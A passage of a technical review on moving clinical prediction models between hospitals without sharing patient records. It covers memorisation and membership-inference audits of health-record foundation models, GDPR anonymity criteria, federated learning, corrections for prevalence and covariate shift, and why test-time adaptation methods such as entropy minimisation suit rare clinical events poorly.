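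There is little sign that this openness has harmed patients. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that researchers searched more than 10,000 US media publications from September 2016 to September 2021 and found no report of anyone re-identifying a patient from publicly available health data. Over the same period, thieves took the records of nearly 100 million people from supposedly secure systems. A news search would miss any re-identification kept secret, so the true number may not be zero.

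### How a model can reveal its training patients

Sending a model in place of records protects patients only if the recipient can't recover the records from it. A model memorises a patient when it retains details specific to that person, beyond the general patterns it learned from everyone. This can allow several kinds of attack, including membership inference, in which an attacker who already has someone's record works out whether it was in the training data.

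Suppose a mortality model predicts a 97% risk of death for a patient who died, but about 80% for other patients with almost the same measurements. The higher prediction suggests that this patient's record, including the outcome, was in the training data. Just knowing that a patient's record was used can be sensitive. If the developers trained the model only on patients of an HIV clinic, it reveals the patient's diagnosis.

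The risk that sharing a model will expose patient data depends on the type of model. A logistic regression such as Kaiser's deterioration model has few coefficients, so it can hold little detail about any one patient. A large neural network can hold far more. Some other models, such as nearest-neighbour models, contain the training records themselves. They predict by looking up the most similar past patients, so sending the model means sending those patients' data.

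### Tests on health-record models

The recent tests concern foundation models, large networks that learn to predict the next event in a patient's record and that developers can then adapt to many tasks. Such a model can continue a partial record, so it might reproduce a real patient's later diagnoses from memorised training data. But a good model can also predict a diagnosis it hasn't memorised, so a correct prediction alone doesn't show memorisation.

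In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested EHRMamba2, which they trained on MIMIC-IV. They took part of a patient's record, removed any codes directly related to a sensitive condition, and had the model generate many continuations. They flagged the patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

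| Sensitive diagnosis | AUROC, demographics only | AUROC, first 50 codes | Patients flagged, first 50 codes | Flags that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infectious disease | 0.55 | 0.74 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 0.62 | 0.75 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health | 0.60 | 0.72 | 202 | 72% |

With demographics alone, the model flagged nobody. The improvement with 50 codes does not by itself show memorisation, because more information would also improve its predictions for new patients. In one case, it predicted HIV after a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and that is a reasonable medical inference. Tonekaboni and colleagues were more concerned about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model generated alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. They see no relevant cue in that record, but drinking often causes falls, so this too may be inference.

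They also changed the patient's age in some of the flagged prompts. If a prediction disappears after a small change, that suggests it was specific to one person. In the two examples presented in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions were similar for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. In a membership inference test on 10,000 samples from the training and test groups, the model was slightly more confident about training patients, but the difference was not statistically significant.

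An average can hide rare patients, so they need a separate check. Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted the model with a patient's age and a code that occurred only once in the training data. Two cases stood out, sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, but both codes strongly imply the sensitive category they were testing for.

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, separated memory from inference more cleanly by comparing a network's behaviour on training patients and on held-out ones. They trained the network, which has 49.5 million weights, on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. When it reconstructed 100 consecutive events and measurements from the preceding record, its accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points higher for training patients than for held-out ones.

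A second test used 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients, all with depression. Each prompt contained just enough of a patient's record to identify it uniquely. The model generated a depression diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for the training patients and 16.8% for the held-out patients. It also did so in 11% to 12% of continuations for similar patients who had no depression diagnosis, so someone who trusted its output would often be wrong. However, the prompts were short, and many of the diagnoses came late in the record, so the test could have missed some memorisation.

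The third test used canaries, which are random data planted in the training records. Stibbe and colleagues added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record and trained a second model on these records. Medical knowledge doesn't help predict such a label, so a model can only recover it from memory. The AUROC for training patients was 0.512 early in training and 0.549 at the best point, compared with 0.500 for held-out patients. The model had therefore memorised something about the group, but too little to reveal most individuals' labels reliably.

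A model was deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients to check that the test could detect strong memorisation. It recovered the training patients' labels almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, and stayed at chance for the rest. A developer with a small dataset should worry more about this result than about the full-scale model's.

Both studies used de-identified records from one Boston hospital and tested what a user could learn from the model's outputs. Neither tested what a target hospital could learn by examining the weights directly. But an ordinary risk model returns one probability and can't write out a patient's history, so it reveals less to an attacker. On this evidence, a model trained on many patients is much safer to send than their records, but it still carries some risk.

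### When a model counts as anonymous

The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. In December 2024, the EDPB answered that it depends on the case, because information about patients in the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and encoding it as numbers does not make it anonymous.

A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant probability that someone could extract that person's data from the model itself or obtain it, deliberately or by accident, through queries. Authorities must consider all means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They may accept less testing for a model that only employees can access than for one that anybody can download.

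A developer who claims that a model is anonymous needs evidence. The EDPB suggests documenting the ratio of training data to weights and testing the model against membership inference, reconstruction and other known attacks, but warns that passing these tests proves resistance only to the attacks tried. The model that Stibbe and colleagues tested had about six training tokens (coded events or measurements) for each weight, while Kaiser's regression had hundreds of thousands of hospital stays for a modest number of coefficients. The risk must be insignificant for every person, and an average over a large cohort, such as an AUROC of 0.549, can't show that no single patient is exposed.

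Whether the model is anonymous also matters to the target hospital. If it is, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, though it still applies to the new patients' data. If the model retains personal data, the target hospital is processing information about the source hospital's patients and must check that the developer trained the model lawfully.

PhysioNet is stricter about models trained on its restricted data. Its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tells researchers to treat every such model as sensitive and to share it only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the source data. That agreement permits only scientific research, which seems to rule out using the weights in routine care. Because the same agreement covers both, anyone entitled to download a MIMIC-trained model could also download MIMIC. In experiments with these datasets, researchers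 could use the source records but go without them to imitate a hospital that can't get them.

### What can travel with the model

A developer can ship a summary with the weights. Each package in the table includes everything in the rows above it, so exposure increases down the table.

| Package | What the target hospital can do with it | What it may expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights alone | Run the model | Anything the model has memorised |
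| Plus event rate and error rates | Compare its own event and alert rates with the source hospital's | Very little, unless the groups are tiny |
| Plus feature statistics, such as means and ranges | See which measurements differ | Extreme values that belong to one patient |
| Plus prototypes | Compare new patients with typical source patients | Individuals, if a prototype represents only a few patients |
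| Plus example records | Compare or retrain on real cases | The patients themselves |

Sharing the event rate exposes almost nothing new, since the model's predictions already give a good idea of it. Feature statistics need more care. A maximum age of 104 describes one real person, and even an average can reveal a patient's value if the developer publishes it before and after adding that patient. If the mean lactate is 2.00 for 100 patients and 2.10 once another is added, the new patient's value is 101 × 2.10 − 100 × 2.00 = 12.1, which indicates severe illness.

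Prototypes can sometimes be computed at the new site instead of being sent from the first hospital. In *Improving Self-training with Prototypical Learning for Source-Free Domain Adaptation on Clinical Text*, Shimizu, Yada and colleagues (2024) started with a model trained on notes from the Mayo Clinic, which kept them. They used the model to classify unlabelled text from elsewhere, then averaged its internal representations of the text in each class. The resulting prototypes contain no source records, but they depend on predictions that may be wrong at the new site.

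Example records expose as much as any other patient data, and the same laws and contracts apply. For MIMIC, PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* states that researchers can't publish even one image or clinical note without the patient's explicit consent, and recommends synthetic examples. A method called "source-free" may still include such records. Gotfrid and colleagues' adaptation method, InputAdapter, has a "source memory", which it searches for similar cases. They define its source-free version as one in which no source sample affects the gradient that trains the adapter. They don't say on their poster whether the memory is still shipped with the model.

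An adapted model may also contain information about the target hospital's patients. If a program updates the model's weights or running averages after each patient, anyone who compares two successive versions could learn something about the patient seen between them, as in the lactate example. Adapting to a few dozen patients is also closer to training the 1,000-patient control than to training the full-scale model. A hospital that returns its adapted model to the vendor, or passes it to a third hospital, therefore needs to repeat the developer's checks. Resetting the model after each patient would avoid most of this exposure.

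### Federated learning

The main alternative is federated learning, which trains one model at several hospitals without gathering their records in one place. A central server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own patients' data and returns only the changes to the weights, which the server combines into a new model. The cycle then repeats. The changes are computed from patients' data and can leak information about it, so this method reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it.

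Pan and colleagues used federated learning to predict sepsis and acute kidney injury at seven eICU hospitals, where the share of patients with sepsis ranged from 0.4% to 20%. Their method looks for inputs that have the same relation to the outcome at every hospital, and the hospitals share the weights for these. Each hospital keeps its own weights for inputs whose relation varies. For example, treatment with lispro, a type of insulin, raised the predicted risk of kidney injury at one hospital and lowered it at others. Compared with several alternatives, including pooling all the records, the method had the best AUROC at three of the seven hospitals for kidney injury and at four for sepsis.

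All seven hospitals took part in the training and supplied outcomes for their own patients. An eighth hospital that received the finished model would need outcomes to fit its own weights for the inputs that vary between hospitals. Including it properly would require the original hospitals to resume training, with their old records still available and new contracts in place. Few have any reason to do this for another hospital's benefit. Every hospital would also have to validate the resulting model again, and it may need new approval under medical-device rules.

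## What unlabelled patients can and cannot reveal

A target hospital that receives a model without its training records still has its own patients' measurements and the model's prediction for each of them. These data are enough to correct some of the model's errors, but only if the hospital can safely assume something about how it differs from the source hospital. Having more patients or the source records would not remove the need for that assumption.

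### Why concept shift can be invisible

Suppose a model predicts death in hospital from a lactate measurement on admission. At the source hospital, 100 of every 1,000 patients have a high lactate, and 40 of them die. Of the other 900, 12 die, so 5.2% of all patients die. The model learns these rates and predicts a risk of 40% for the first group and 1.3% for the second. The target hospital admits patients with exactly the same measurements but treats them earlier. This halves the deaths to 20 and 6, so every prediction is now twice the true risk.

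An adaptation method that uses only the measurements receives the same data at both hospitals, so it must produce the same predictions at both. Leaving the model unchanged gives wrong predictions at the target hospital. Halving the predictions corrects them there, but the same method would also halve the correct predictions at a hospital that treats patients as the source hospital does. Adding treatment orders to the inputs would help only a little, because the method could then detect that patients get antibiotics sooner, but not how much this lowers their risk.

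*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even perfect knowledge of the source distribution p(x, y) and the target inputs p(x) is not enough to work out a model's accuracy at the target, unless some assumption determines the target's p(y | x). Estimating a model's accuracy there is therefore as hard as finding the best possible model. If a hospital can't tell how to correct its model, it also can't tell from inputs alone whether the model needs correcting.

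Assuming that p(y | x) is unchanged is not always enough either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents theorems by Ben-David and others on when adaptation must fail. In one of them, covariate shift holds and the unlabelled data from the two sites are similar by a standard measure, but the adapted model can have an error above one half with high probability. Knowing that patients with the same measurements have the same risk at both hospitals does not help with patients unlike any that the source hospital treated. The theorems also require that a single model can predict well at both sites, which a hospital cannot check without outcomes.

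### How common such shifts are

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how often p(y | x) changes in tabular data, the format of most health records. Their testbed, WhyShift, uses US census and traffic data. They trained models in one state or city, tested them in others, and found 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. They then split each drop in accuracy into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different p(y | x). The second part was larger in 80% of the pairs (87% in a more detailed breakdown in the same paper).

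Missing variables may be the main reason p(y | x) changes from place to place. A model trained to predict income in California lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. Adding a variable for how well people speak English cut the loss to 2.1 points. Health records also omit things that affect risk, such as diet, exercise and income. Images, by contrast, usually contain nearly everything needed to name the object, so p(y | x) changes less.

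The 80% figure probably overstates how common concept shift is, because Liu and colleagues looked only at pairs with a large loss and counted any change in p(y | x), including the change that a new event rate causes by itself. None of their data came from hospital records, for which the evidence is thin and mixed. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) describes a readmission model whose accuracy fell from 70% on general patients to 53% on patients with heart failure, mainly because of covariate shift. In the same study, a model of insurance coverage lost 18 points between Nebraska and Louisiana, mainly because p(y | x) changed.

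*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) examines a mortality model trained on eICU patients in the Midwest and tested on patients in the South. Retraining on an age-balanced sample removed 37% of the performance loss, so the age mix accounted for a good part of it. Differences in vital signs among patients of the same age and background also contributed.

*AdapTable* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that in TableShift, which includes several health tasks, models tended to lose more performance where the event rate had changed more. This is weaker support for correcting prevalence than it seems, because a covariate shift, such as an influx of older patients, can also change the event rate.

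All of these researchers had outcomes from both sites. A target hospital without outcomes can't make the same breakdown for its own patients.

### Correcting for a known change in prevalence

For a pure prevalence shift, Bayes' theorem gives an exact correction. If π is the event rate, the odds of the event for a patient with measurements x are

odds = [p(x | event) / p(x | no event)] × [π / (1 − π)].

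A pure prevalence shift leaves the first factor unchanged, so it cancels when the target's odds are divided by the source's:

new odds = old odds × [π_target / (1 − π_target)] / [π_source / (1 − π_source)].

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) gives the same formula for any number of classes. If the event rate rises from 5.2% to 11.8%, the odds of an event rise from 0.055 to 0.134, so the formula multiplies each patient's odds by about 2.44. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 0.61, a corrected risk of about 38%.

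The AUROC stays the same, but the alerts change. With a 15% threshold on the corrected risk, staff get an alert for every patient whose original prediction was above 6.7%.

Clinical researchers already use this correction. One prostate cancer model was fitted to men of whom 45.6% had significant cancer. To compare it with a calculator from a population where the rate was 24.5%, *Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men* subtracts the log-odds of the first rate from the model's intercept and adds the log-odds of the second. This lowers a predicted risk of 50% to 28%. The paper warns that the assumptions about the population "might be critical".

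*Prevalence dependent calibration of a predictive model for nasal carriage* (Elias, Heuschmann and colleagues, 2013) presents a score for the risk that a newly admitted patient carries MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium. The researchers developed it on 3,091 patients at a hospital in Würzburg, of whom 2.3% were carriers, and tested it on 2,043 later patients, of whom 1.7% were carriers. Correcting for the lower carriage rate subtracts about 12 points from each score, which has the same effect as making every patient 12 years younger. The correction improved calibration, but this was an easy test because the hospital was the same and the researchers knew the new carriage rate from cultures.

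If the shift is of another kind, correcting the model with the true event rate still doesn't give the right risks. In the lactate example, the rate fell from 5.2% to 2.6% because treatment halved every patient's risk. The formula multiplies the odds by 0.49, so the 40% prediction becomes 24.5%, but the true risk is 20%. The corrected model predicts about 30 deaths per 1,000 patients. The actual number is 26 and the original model predicts 52, so a rough correction with a known rate can still be worth making.

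### Estimating the event rate by counting flagged patients

The target hospital usually doesn't know its event rate for the exact outcome the model predicts. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduced black-box shift estimation, which estimates this rate from the share of the target hospital's patients that the model flags. The method also needs the model's sensitivity (the share of patients with the event whom it flags) and false-positive rate (the share of patients without the event whom it flags), both measured at the source hospital.

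Suppose these are 70% and 10%, and the model flags 16% of patients at the target hospital. If the target's event rate is π, then

0.16 = 0.70π + 0.10(1 − π), so π = (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.10.

The estimated event rate is 10%. Lipton and colleagues prove that such estimates converge to the truth as the two hospitals' samples grow, under three conditions. The shift must be a pure prevalence shift, every outcome that occurs at the target must also occur at the source, and the model must flag patients with the event at a different rate from those without it. The model's probabilities do not need to be calibrated.

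The developer can measure the sensitivity and false-positive rate on held-out source patients. According to *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025), the confusion matrix, which contains these rates, depends only on the source distribution. The developer can therefore ship the two rates with the model. To correct each patient's risk, the hospital also needs the source event rate.

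When events are rare, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the false-positive rate. Suppose the false-positive rate at the target hospital is 13%, perhaps because patients without the event are sicker there. The true event rate is then (0.16 − 0.13) / (0.70 − 0.13), or about 5.3%. A change of three percentage points in the false-positive rate makes the estimate almost twice the true rate. Most patients don't have the event, so a small increase in how often the model flags them adds many flags. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes more generally that inverting the confusion matrix can amplify slight errors in it.

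If the source event rate was 5.2%, the hospital in this example has almost the same rate. But the correction, which uses the estimate of 10%, would roughly double every patient's odds and raise a 20% risk to 34%.

Sampling error also affects the estimate. With 1,000 target patients, the 95% interval around the estimate of 10% runs from about 6% to 14%, even if the source rates are exact. With 10,000 patients, it narrows to between 9% and 11%. More patients don't reduce the error from a changed false-positive rate, so a large hospital's estimate could have a narrow interval and still be wrong.

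### Estimating it by expectation-maximisation

Saerens and colleagues estimate the hospital's event rate with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The starting estimate is the source event rate. The first step corrects every patient's predicted risk for the current estimate, and the second takes the average corrected risk as the new estimate. The steps repeat until the estimate stops changing. The hospital needs only the model's predictions and the source event rate.

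In the example above, the source event rate is 5.2%, and patients at the source hospital have a risk of 27.7% if flagged and 1.8% if not. If 16% of the target's patients are flagged, the average prediction is 5.9%. Correcting the predictions for an event rate of 5.9% raises the average to 6.6%. Repeating the correction with each new average raises it to 7.3%, and it eventually settles at 10%, the same estimate as black-box shift estimation.

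The first figure, 5.9%, is also the true event rate if the shift is a pure covariate shift, because the model's predictions are then still right. EM moves on from 5.9% to 10% only because it assumes a prevalence shift. The same 16% is consistent with at least three situations:

| What changed at the target hospital | Event rate | Risk of a flagged patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mix of patients (covariate shift) | 5.9% | 28% |
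| The event rate alone (prevalence shift) | 10% | 44% |
| The false-positive rate, from 10% to 13% | 5.3% | 23% |

Garg and colleagues prove a similar result for a model with one continuous measurement. The same unlabelled data could come from either a covariate shift or a prevalence shift, and the model's error differs between the two, so a method that estimates the error correctly in one case must get it wrong in the other.

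EM also needs a model that was well calibrated at the source hospital. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that EM converges to the truth if the model is calibrated and separates the two groups of patients. In a two-class example, the paper finds that the error grows with both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. If the model in the running example predicted 35% for flagged patients instead of the correct 27.7%, EM would converge to 14.5% instead of 10%.

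Developers can calibrate a model on held-out source patients before they ship it. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) recommends doing this before EM. In Garg, Wu and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data and images, EM with calibration had up to ten times lower squared error than black-box shift estimation, but without calibration EM can do worse. EM's advantage comes from using each patient's predicted risk, whereas black-box shift estimation counts flagged patients and so treats a patient just above the threshold like one far above it. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes the two approaches as the state of the art.

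EM and the confusion-matrix method can both misestimate class proportions substantially, even when only those proportions have changed, as both methods assume. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data split evenly between two classes, then tested it on samples with other proportions. When one class made up 10% of the sample, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%, on average over ten runs. At 20%, the estimates were 21.4% and 24.2%. The estimates were too close to the training value of 50%, probably because the network's probabilities were imperfect. The corrections still helped. At a true share of 10%, EM raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when the true share was used.

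### When a prevalence shift is plausible

Lipton and colleagues argue that the label shift assumption suits diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms. *Survival Inference with Label-Shifted, Label-Censored Source Data and Unlabeled Target Data* (Zong, Ma and Van Keilegom, 2025) gives the example of white blood cell counts before and after measures to prevent infection. Patients with pneumonia have similar counts in both periods, but a patient with a given count is less likely to have pneumonia once fewer people are infected.

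The assumption therefore suits sepsis detection better than mortality prediction. Age and chronic illness help to cause death, so for mortality it is more natural to assume that p(y | x) stays the same while the mix of patients changes. Even for sepsis, the assumption holds only roughly. Sepsis from pneumonia and sepsis from a urinary infection look different in the record, so if a larger share of the target hospital's cases are of one kind, its septic patients will differ as a group from the source hospital's.

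### Why covariate shift needs the source records

A covariate shift does harm when the target hospital has many patients of a type that was rare in the training data. The standard remedy is to retrain the model, weighting each source patient by r(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x). A type that makes up 2% of patients at the source hospital and 10% at the target gets a weight of 5. Under covariate shift, the weighted error on source patients equals the expected error at the target.

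Gao, Mar and Chen (2021), in *More Generalizable Models For Sepsis Detection Under Covariate Shift*, tried this on 3,031 eICU patients, about half of them with sepsis. They created an artificial shift by splitting the patients by blood pressure. The best weights raised a logistic regression's AUROC on the shifted patients from 0.673 to 0.707, while a model trained on both groups reached 0.790. A random forest, which can fit more complicated patterns, started at 0.773 and gained at most 0.018. A neural network's AUROC rose from 0.694 to 0.715, but the same weights worsened its Brier score from 0.210 to 0.234.

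The method retrains the model on the source patients' records and outcomes, so the target hospital could not carry it out alone. The hospital could send summaries of its data to the developer and ask for a reweighted model.

### Why entropy minimisation suits rare events badly

Many test-time adaptation methods, including TENT, change a model's weights so that its predictions become more confident. They minimise entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a predicted risk p it is

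H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is zero at a risk of 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), on medical images, calls this the dominant choice in test-time adaptation and notes that it assumes that predictions with lower entropy are more often correct.

The assumption is reasonable for photographs, where a picture shows either a cat or a dog and an uncertain prediction usually means that the model is performing poorly. But if 20 of 100 similar patients will deteriorate, the correct risk prediction for each of them is 20%, and a more confident prediction is worse. Kim and colleagues add that networks trained on tabular data may not learn separate clusters for the classes. They compared a credit dataset with one of handwritten digits, and only the digits formed clusters by label.

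The derivative of the entropy with respect to the predicted risk p is ln((1 − p)/p), which is positive for any p below 50%. Lowering the entropy therefore moves every prediction below 50% towards zero. This includes a flagged patient at 20%, even though 20% may be several times the average risk and well above the alert threshold. Kaiser's deterioration model, for example, alerts nurses at 8%.

The derivative with respect to the log-odds z is −z p(1 − p). For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, a gradient step of size 1 on the log-odds lowers the prediction to 16.7%, and a second lowers it to 13.8%. Among risks below 50%, the gradient is largest at about 18%. It therefore has the most effect on patients at moderate risk, for whom an alert is most likely to be useful.

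*CAMA* (2026), a paper on models that combine images and text, proves that when every case in a batch has the same most likely class, each entropy-minimisation step on the outputs widens that class's lead, so the batch collapses onto it. The average probability of the leading class is at least exp(−L), where L is the average entropy. On a ward where every patient's predicted risk is below 50%, the leading class is always "no event". Once L falls to 0.01, the average predicted risk is at most 1%, whatever the true event rate. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) reports the same tendency in images where one of two classes covers most of the picture.

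A common remedy is to add a term that rewards a balanced spread of predictions. *SPDIM* (2024), which adapts models of brain-wave recordings, includes this term because minimising entropy alone may put all the test data in one class. SHOT, a widely used image method, does the same. With two outcomes, the term is highest when the average predicted risk is 50%. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026) calls this a "large and systematically wrong target" for a class that occurs in a few percent of images.

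The combined loss is the average entropy of the individual predictions minus the entropy of the average prediction. Suppose a hospital has an event rate of 5.2% and a perfect model gives each patient a risk of either 0% or 100%. Its loss is 0 − 0.20 = −0.20. A model that gives a randomly chosen half of the patients a risk of 100% and the rest 0% has a lower loss, 0 − 0.69 = −0.69, so minimising the loss would favour the random model over the perfect one.

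Replacing 50% with a realistic event rate would remove this error, but the hospital would have to know that rate. If it used the source hospital's rate, the method would pull predictions towards a value that may not apply to its own patients.

These calculations treat each patient's prediction as if the program could change it separately. In practice, the program changes weights that all patients share, so a step based on one patient can also change the predictions for others. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) shows that, in a model whose log-odds are a weighted sum of features, a step based on patient A changes patient B's log-odds in proportion to the similarity of their features, measured by v(A) · v(B).

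Suppose the program takes a step of size 1 on a patient at 5%, for whom z p(1 − p) is −0.14. A flagged patient's log-odds then fall by 0.07 if the product of the two patients' features is 0.5, and rise by 0.07 if it is −0.5. Adapting to a ward full of low-risk patients could thus lower or raise a high-risk patient's prediction, depending on the features and on which weights the program may change. The gradient argument is a reason to expect harm with rare events, but only experiments can show how much a given network's predictions worsen.

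### Which assumptions a hospital could check

| Correction | What must come from the source hospital | Assumption | Check without local outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence correction, local event rate known | Event rate | Patients with the event look the same at both hospitals, and so do those without it | Partial; knowing the rate already takes outcomes |
| EM | Event rate, and a model calibrated there | The same | Partial; the developer can check the calibration at the source |
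| Black-box shift estimation | Event rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate | The same | Partial, with error rates at several thresholds |
| Reweighting for covariate shift | All training records | The same measurements mean the same risk, and the source had patients of every kind | Only whether the source had similar patients |
| Entropy minimisation | Nothing beyond the model | Confident predictions are more often right | No |
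| Entropy minimisation with a balance term | Nothing beyond the model | The same, and about half of patients have the event | Staff usually know that the second part is false |

The partial check for a prevalence shift compares the event rates estimated at two or more alert thresholds. Suppose the first threshold gives an estimate of 10% for the target hospital, and at a second, higher threshold the model had a sensitivity of 40% and a false-positive rate of 3% at the source hospital. If the 10% estimate is right, the model should flag 6.7% of the target's patients at the second threshold. If it flags only 5%, the second estimate is (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.40 − 0.03), or 5.4%, which conflicts with the first. If there are enough patients to rule out chance, the hospital would know that something other than the event rate had changed and that it shouldn't trust the correction.

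Agreement between the thresholds proves much less. In the lactate example, the target patients' measurements are identical to the source patients', so every threshold gives an estimate of 5.2% and the check detects no error, even though the true rate is 2.6%.

*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers formal tests for changes in the inputs, the event rate, p(x | y) and p(y | x). Without outcomes from the target hospital, only the test on the inputs is possible, and that test needs source data for comparison. With outcomes for a random sample of 400 target patients, the hospital could estimate its event rate to within about three percentage points, usually enough to tell 10% from 5.3%. To learn whether the risk had changed more for some patients than others, it would need enough outcomes at each level of predicted risk.

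## Experiments that adapt without local outcomes

Researchers test adaptation without local outcomes on previously collected data, hiding the target patients' outcomes while the model is adapted and then using them to score its predictions. Few of these experiments use health records, and even fewer test a model on data from a new hospital. The methods change the model's input data, its internal normalisation and weights, its final classification step, or its output probabilities.

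### Changing the inputs

The least intrusive approach leaves the model frozen and changes only the format of its inputs. Staff convert the units and match local test names to the developer's variables, which is easier with data standards such as OMOP and FHIR. However, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Generate Portable Representations for Clinical Time Series Data Using LLMs?* that a common format does not guarantee that the inputs will stay predictive at a new site. Two hospitals can store lactate under the same code and in the same unit but order the test for different kinds of patients.

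Quantile alignment goes further and replaces each value with the source value of the same rank. If 90% of target patients have a lactate below 4 and 90% of source patients have one below 3, a target value of 4 becomes 3. The developer has to ship the source quantiles. The method corrects for differences in how the two laboratories' instruments read, but if the target's patients are sicker, it wrongly makes them look like the source's patients. *AutoAdapt* cites two other methods from 2026, describing OTTEHR as moving structured record features across domains and PRAM as retrieving related local patients.

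Ji and colleagues' method, Record2Vec, turns the patient record into text. A program lists every measurement from a 48-hour window with its time and unit. A large language model writes a short clinical summary from the list, and a second language model converts the summary into a fixed-length list of numbers. A small predictor, trained at the source hospital, takes those numbers as input. Neither language model is trained on the patients' data.

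Ji and colleagues trained predictors on MIMIC-IV from Boston or HiRID from Bern, and tested them on PPICU, a private dataset of 39,000 stays from another hospital system. Predictors trained on either dataset had an AUROC of 0.72 for death in hospital, compared with 0.89 for a predictor trained on PPICU's own summaries.

Models that used hourly grids of numbers had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, with all three methods of filling gaps in the data. This baseline seems too weak to show much. The mortality models that moved from the United States to a Chinese hospital kept AUROCs above 0.81 with ordinary numerical inputs, so a fall to 0.50 suggests that something in the grids did not match between sites. For predicting death, the language model's summaries were barely better than text from a fixed template, which scored 0.72 from Bern and 0.71 from Boston. The summaries helped more with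 predicting the remaining length of stay, reducing the average error by about a third compared with the template.

A hospital cannot add Record2Vec to a model it already has, because the developer must train the predictor on summaries. Both hospitals would also need the same versions of the two language models. Ji and colleagues list privacy, cost and delay as obstacles to routine use.

### Changing normalisation statistics and weights

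Many neural networks contain batch normalisation layers, which standardise each internal signal h:

output = γ (h − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. A frozen network uses the μ and σ of the source patients. TENT, an entropy-minimisation method, works as follows:

1. It collects a batch of new patients and replaces μ and σ with the batch's own values.
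2. It computes the patients' predicted risks and the average entropy of those predictions.
3. It changes γ and β by a small step that lowers the entropy, and leaves all other weights alone.
4. It carries the new values over to the next batch.

Even replacing μ and σ can do harm. Suppose a signal rises with severity of illness and has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 at the source hospital. At a hospital with sicker patients, the mean is 3. After the replacement, a patient with a value of 3 counts as average instead of one standard deviation above average. The replacement would be a good correction if a laboratory instrument had caused the higher mean. Lowering the entropy then pushes the predicted risks of rare events towards zero.

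SAR adds two safeguards to this approach by skipping patients whose predictions look unreliable and favouring weights for which a small change would barely affect the entropy. SHOT freezes the final classifier and retrains the encoder, the part of the network that turns the inputs into an internal representation. It trains on pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions treated as outcomes.

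CoTTA also learns from the model's predictions, but it keeps a second copy of the network, the teacher, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the working copy's weights. The teacher makes predictions for several altered versions of each input, and CoTTA trains the working copy to match the average prediction. It occasionally restores weights to their original values to limit the build-up of errors.

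### Changing the classifier

T3A leaves the encoder alone and needs no gradient steps. The final layer of a risk model can hold one vector of weights for "event" and another for "no event", and the network compares each patient's representation with both. T3A updates these vectors:

1. It starts with the two vectors as prototypes.
2. For each new patient, it computes the representation and a provisional prediction.
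3. If the prediction is confident, it stores the representation under the predicted outcome.
4. It replaces each prototype with the average of the representations stored for that outcome.
5. It compares the patient with the updated prototypes to make the final prediction.

When events are rare, few representations reach the "event" store. At an event rate of 5.5%, 100 patients include only five or six with the event, and the model may not be confident about any of them. One wrong entry can then move the prototype a long way. Lu and Nemati note that T3A also cannot help if the encoder represents the new hospital's patients badly.

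### What image methods assume

TENT, SHOT, SAR, CoTTA and T3A were developed for images. A program can process many images at once, so it can estimate μ and σ well. The classes are often about equally common, and images of the same class tend to form clusters inside the network. A mirrored image of a cat still shows a cat, so CoTTA can alter its inputs without changing the correct label.

Test-time adaptation is harder with hospital data because patients arrive a few at a time, events are rare, measurements are irregular and often missing, and patients with the same outcome may not cluster together. Lu and Nemati adapted CoTTA to health records by hiding some measurements instead of altering images, but hiding a patient's oxygen saturation may remove the best evidence that they will soon need a ventilator.

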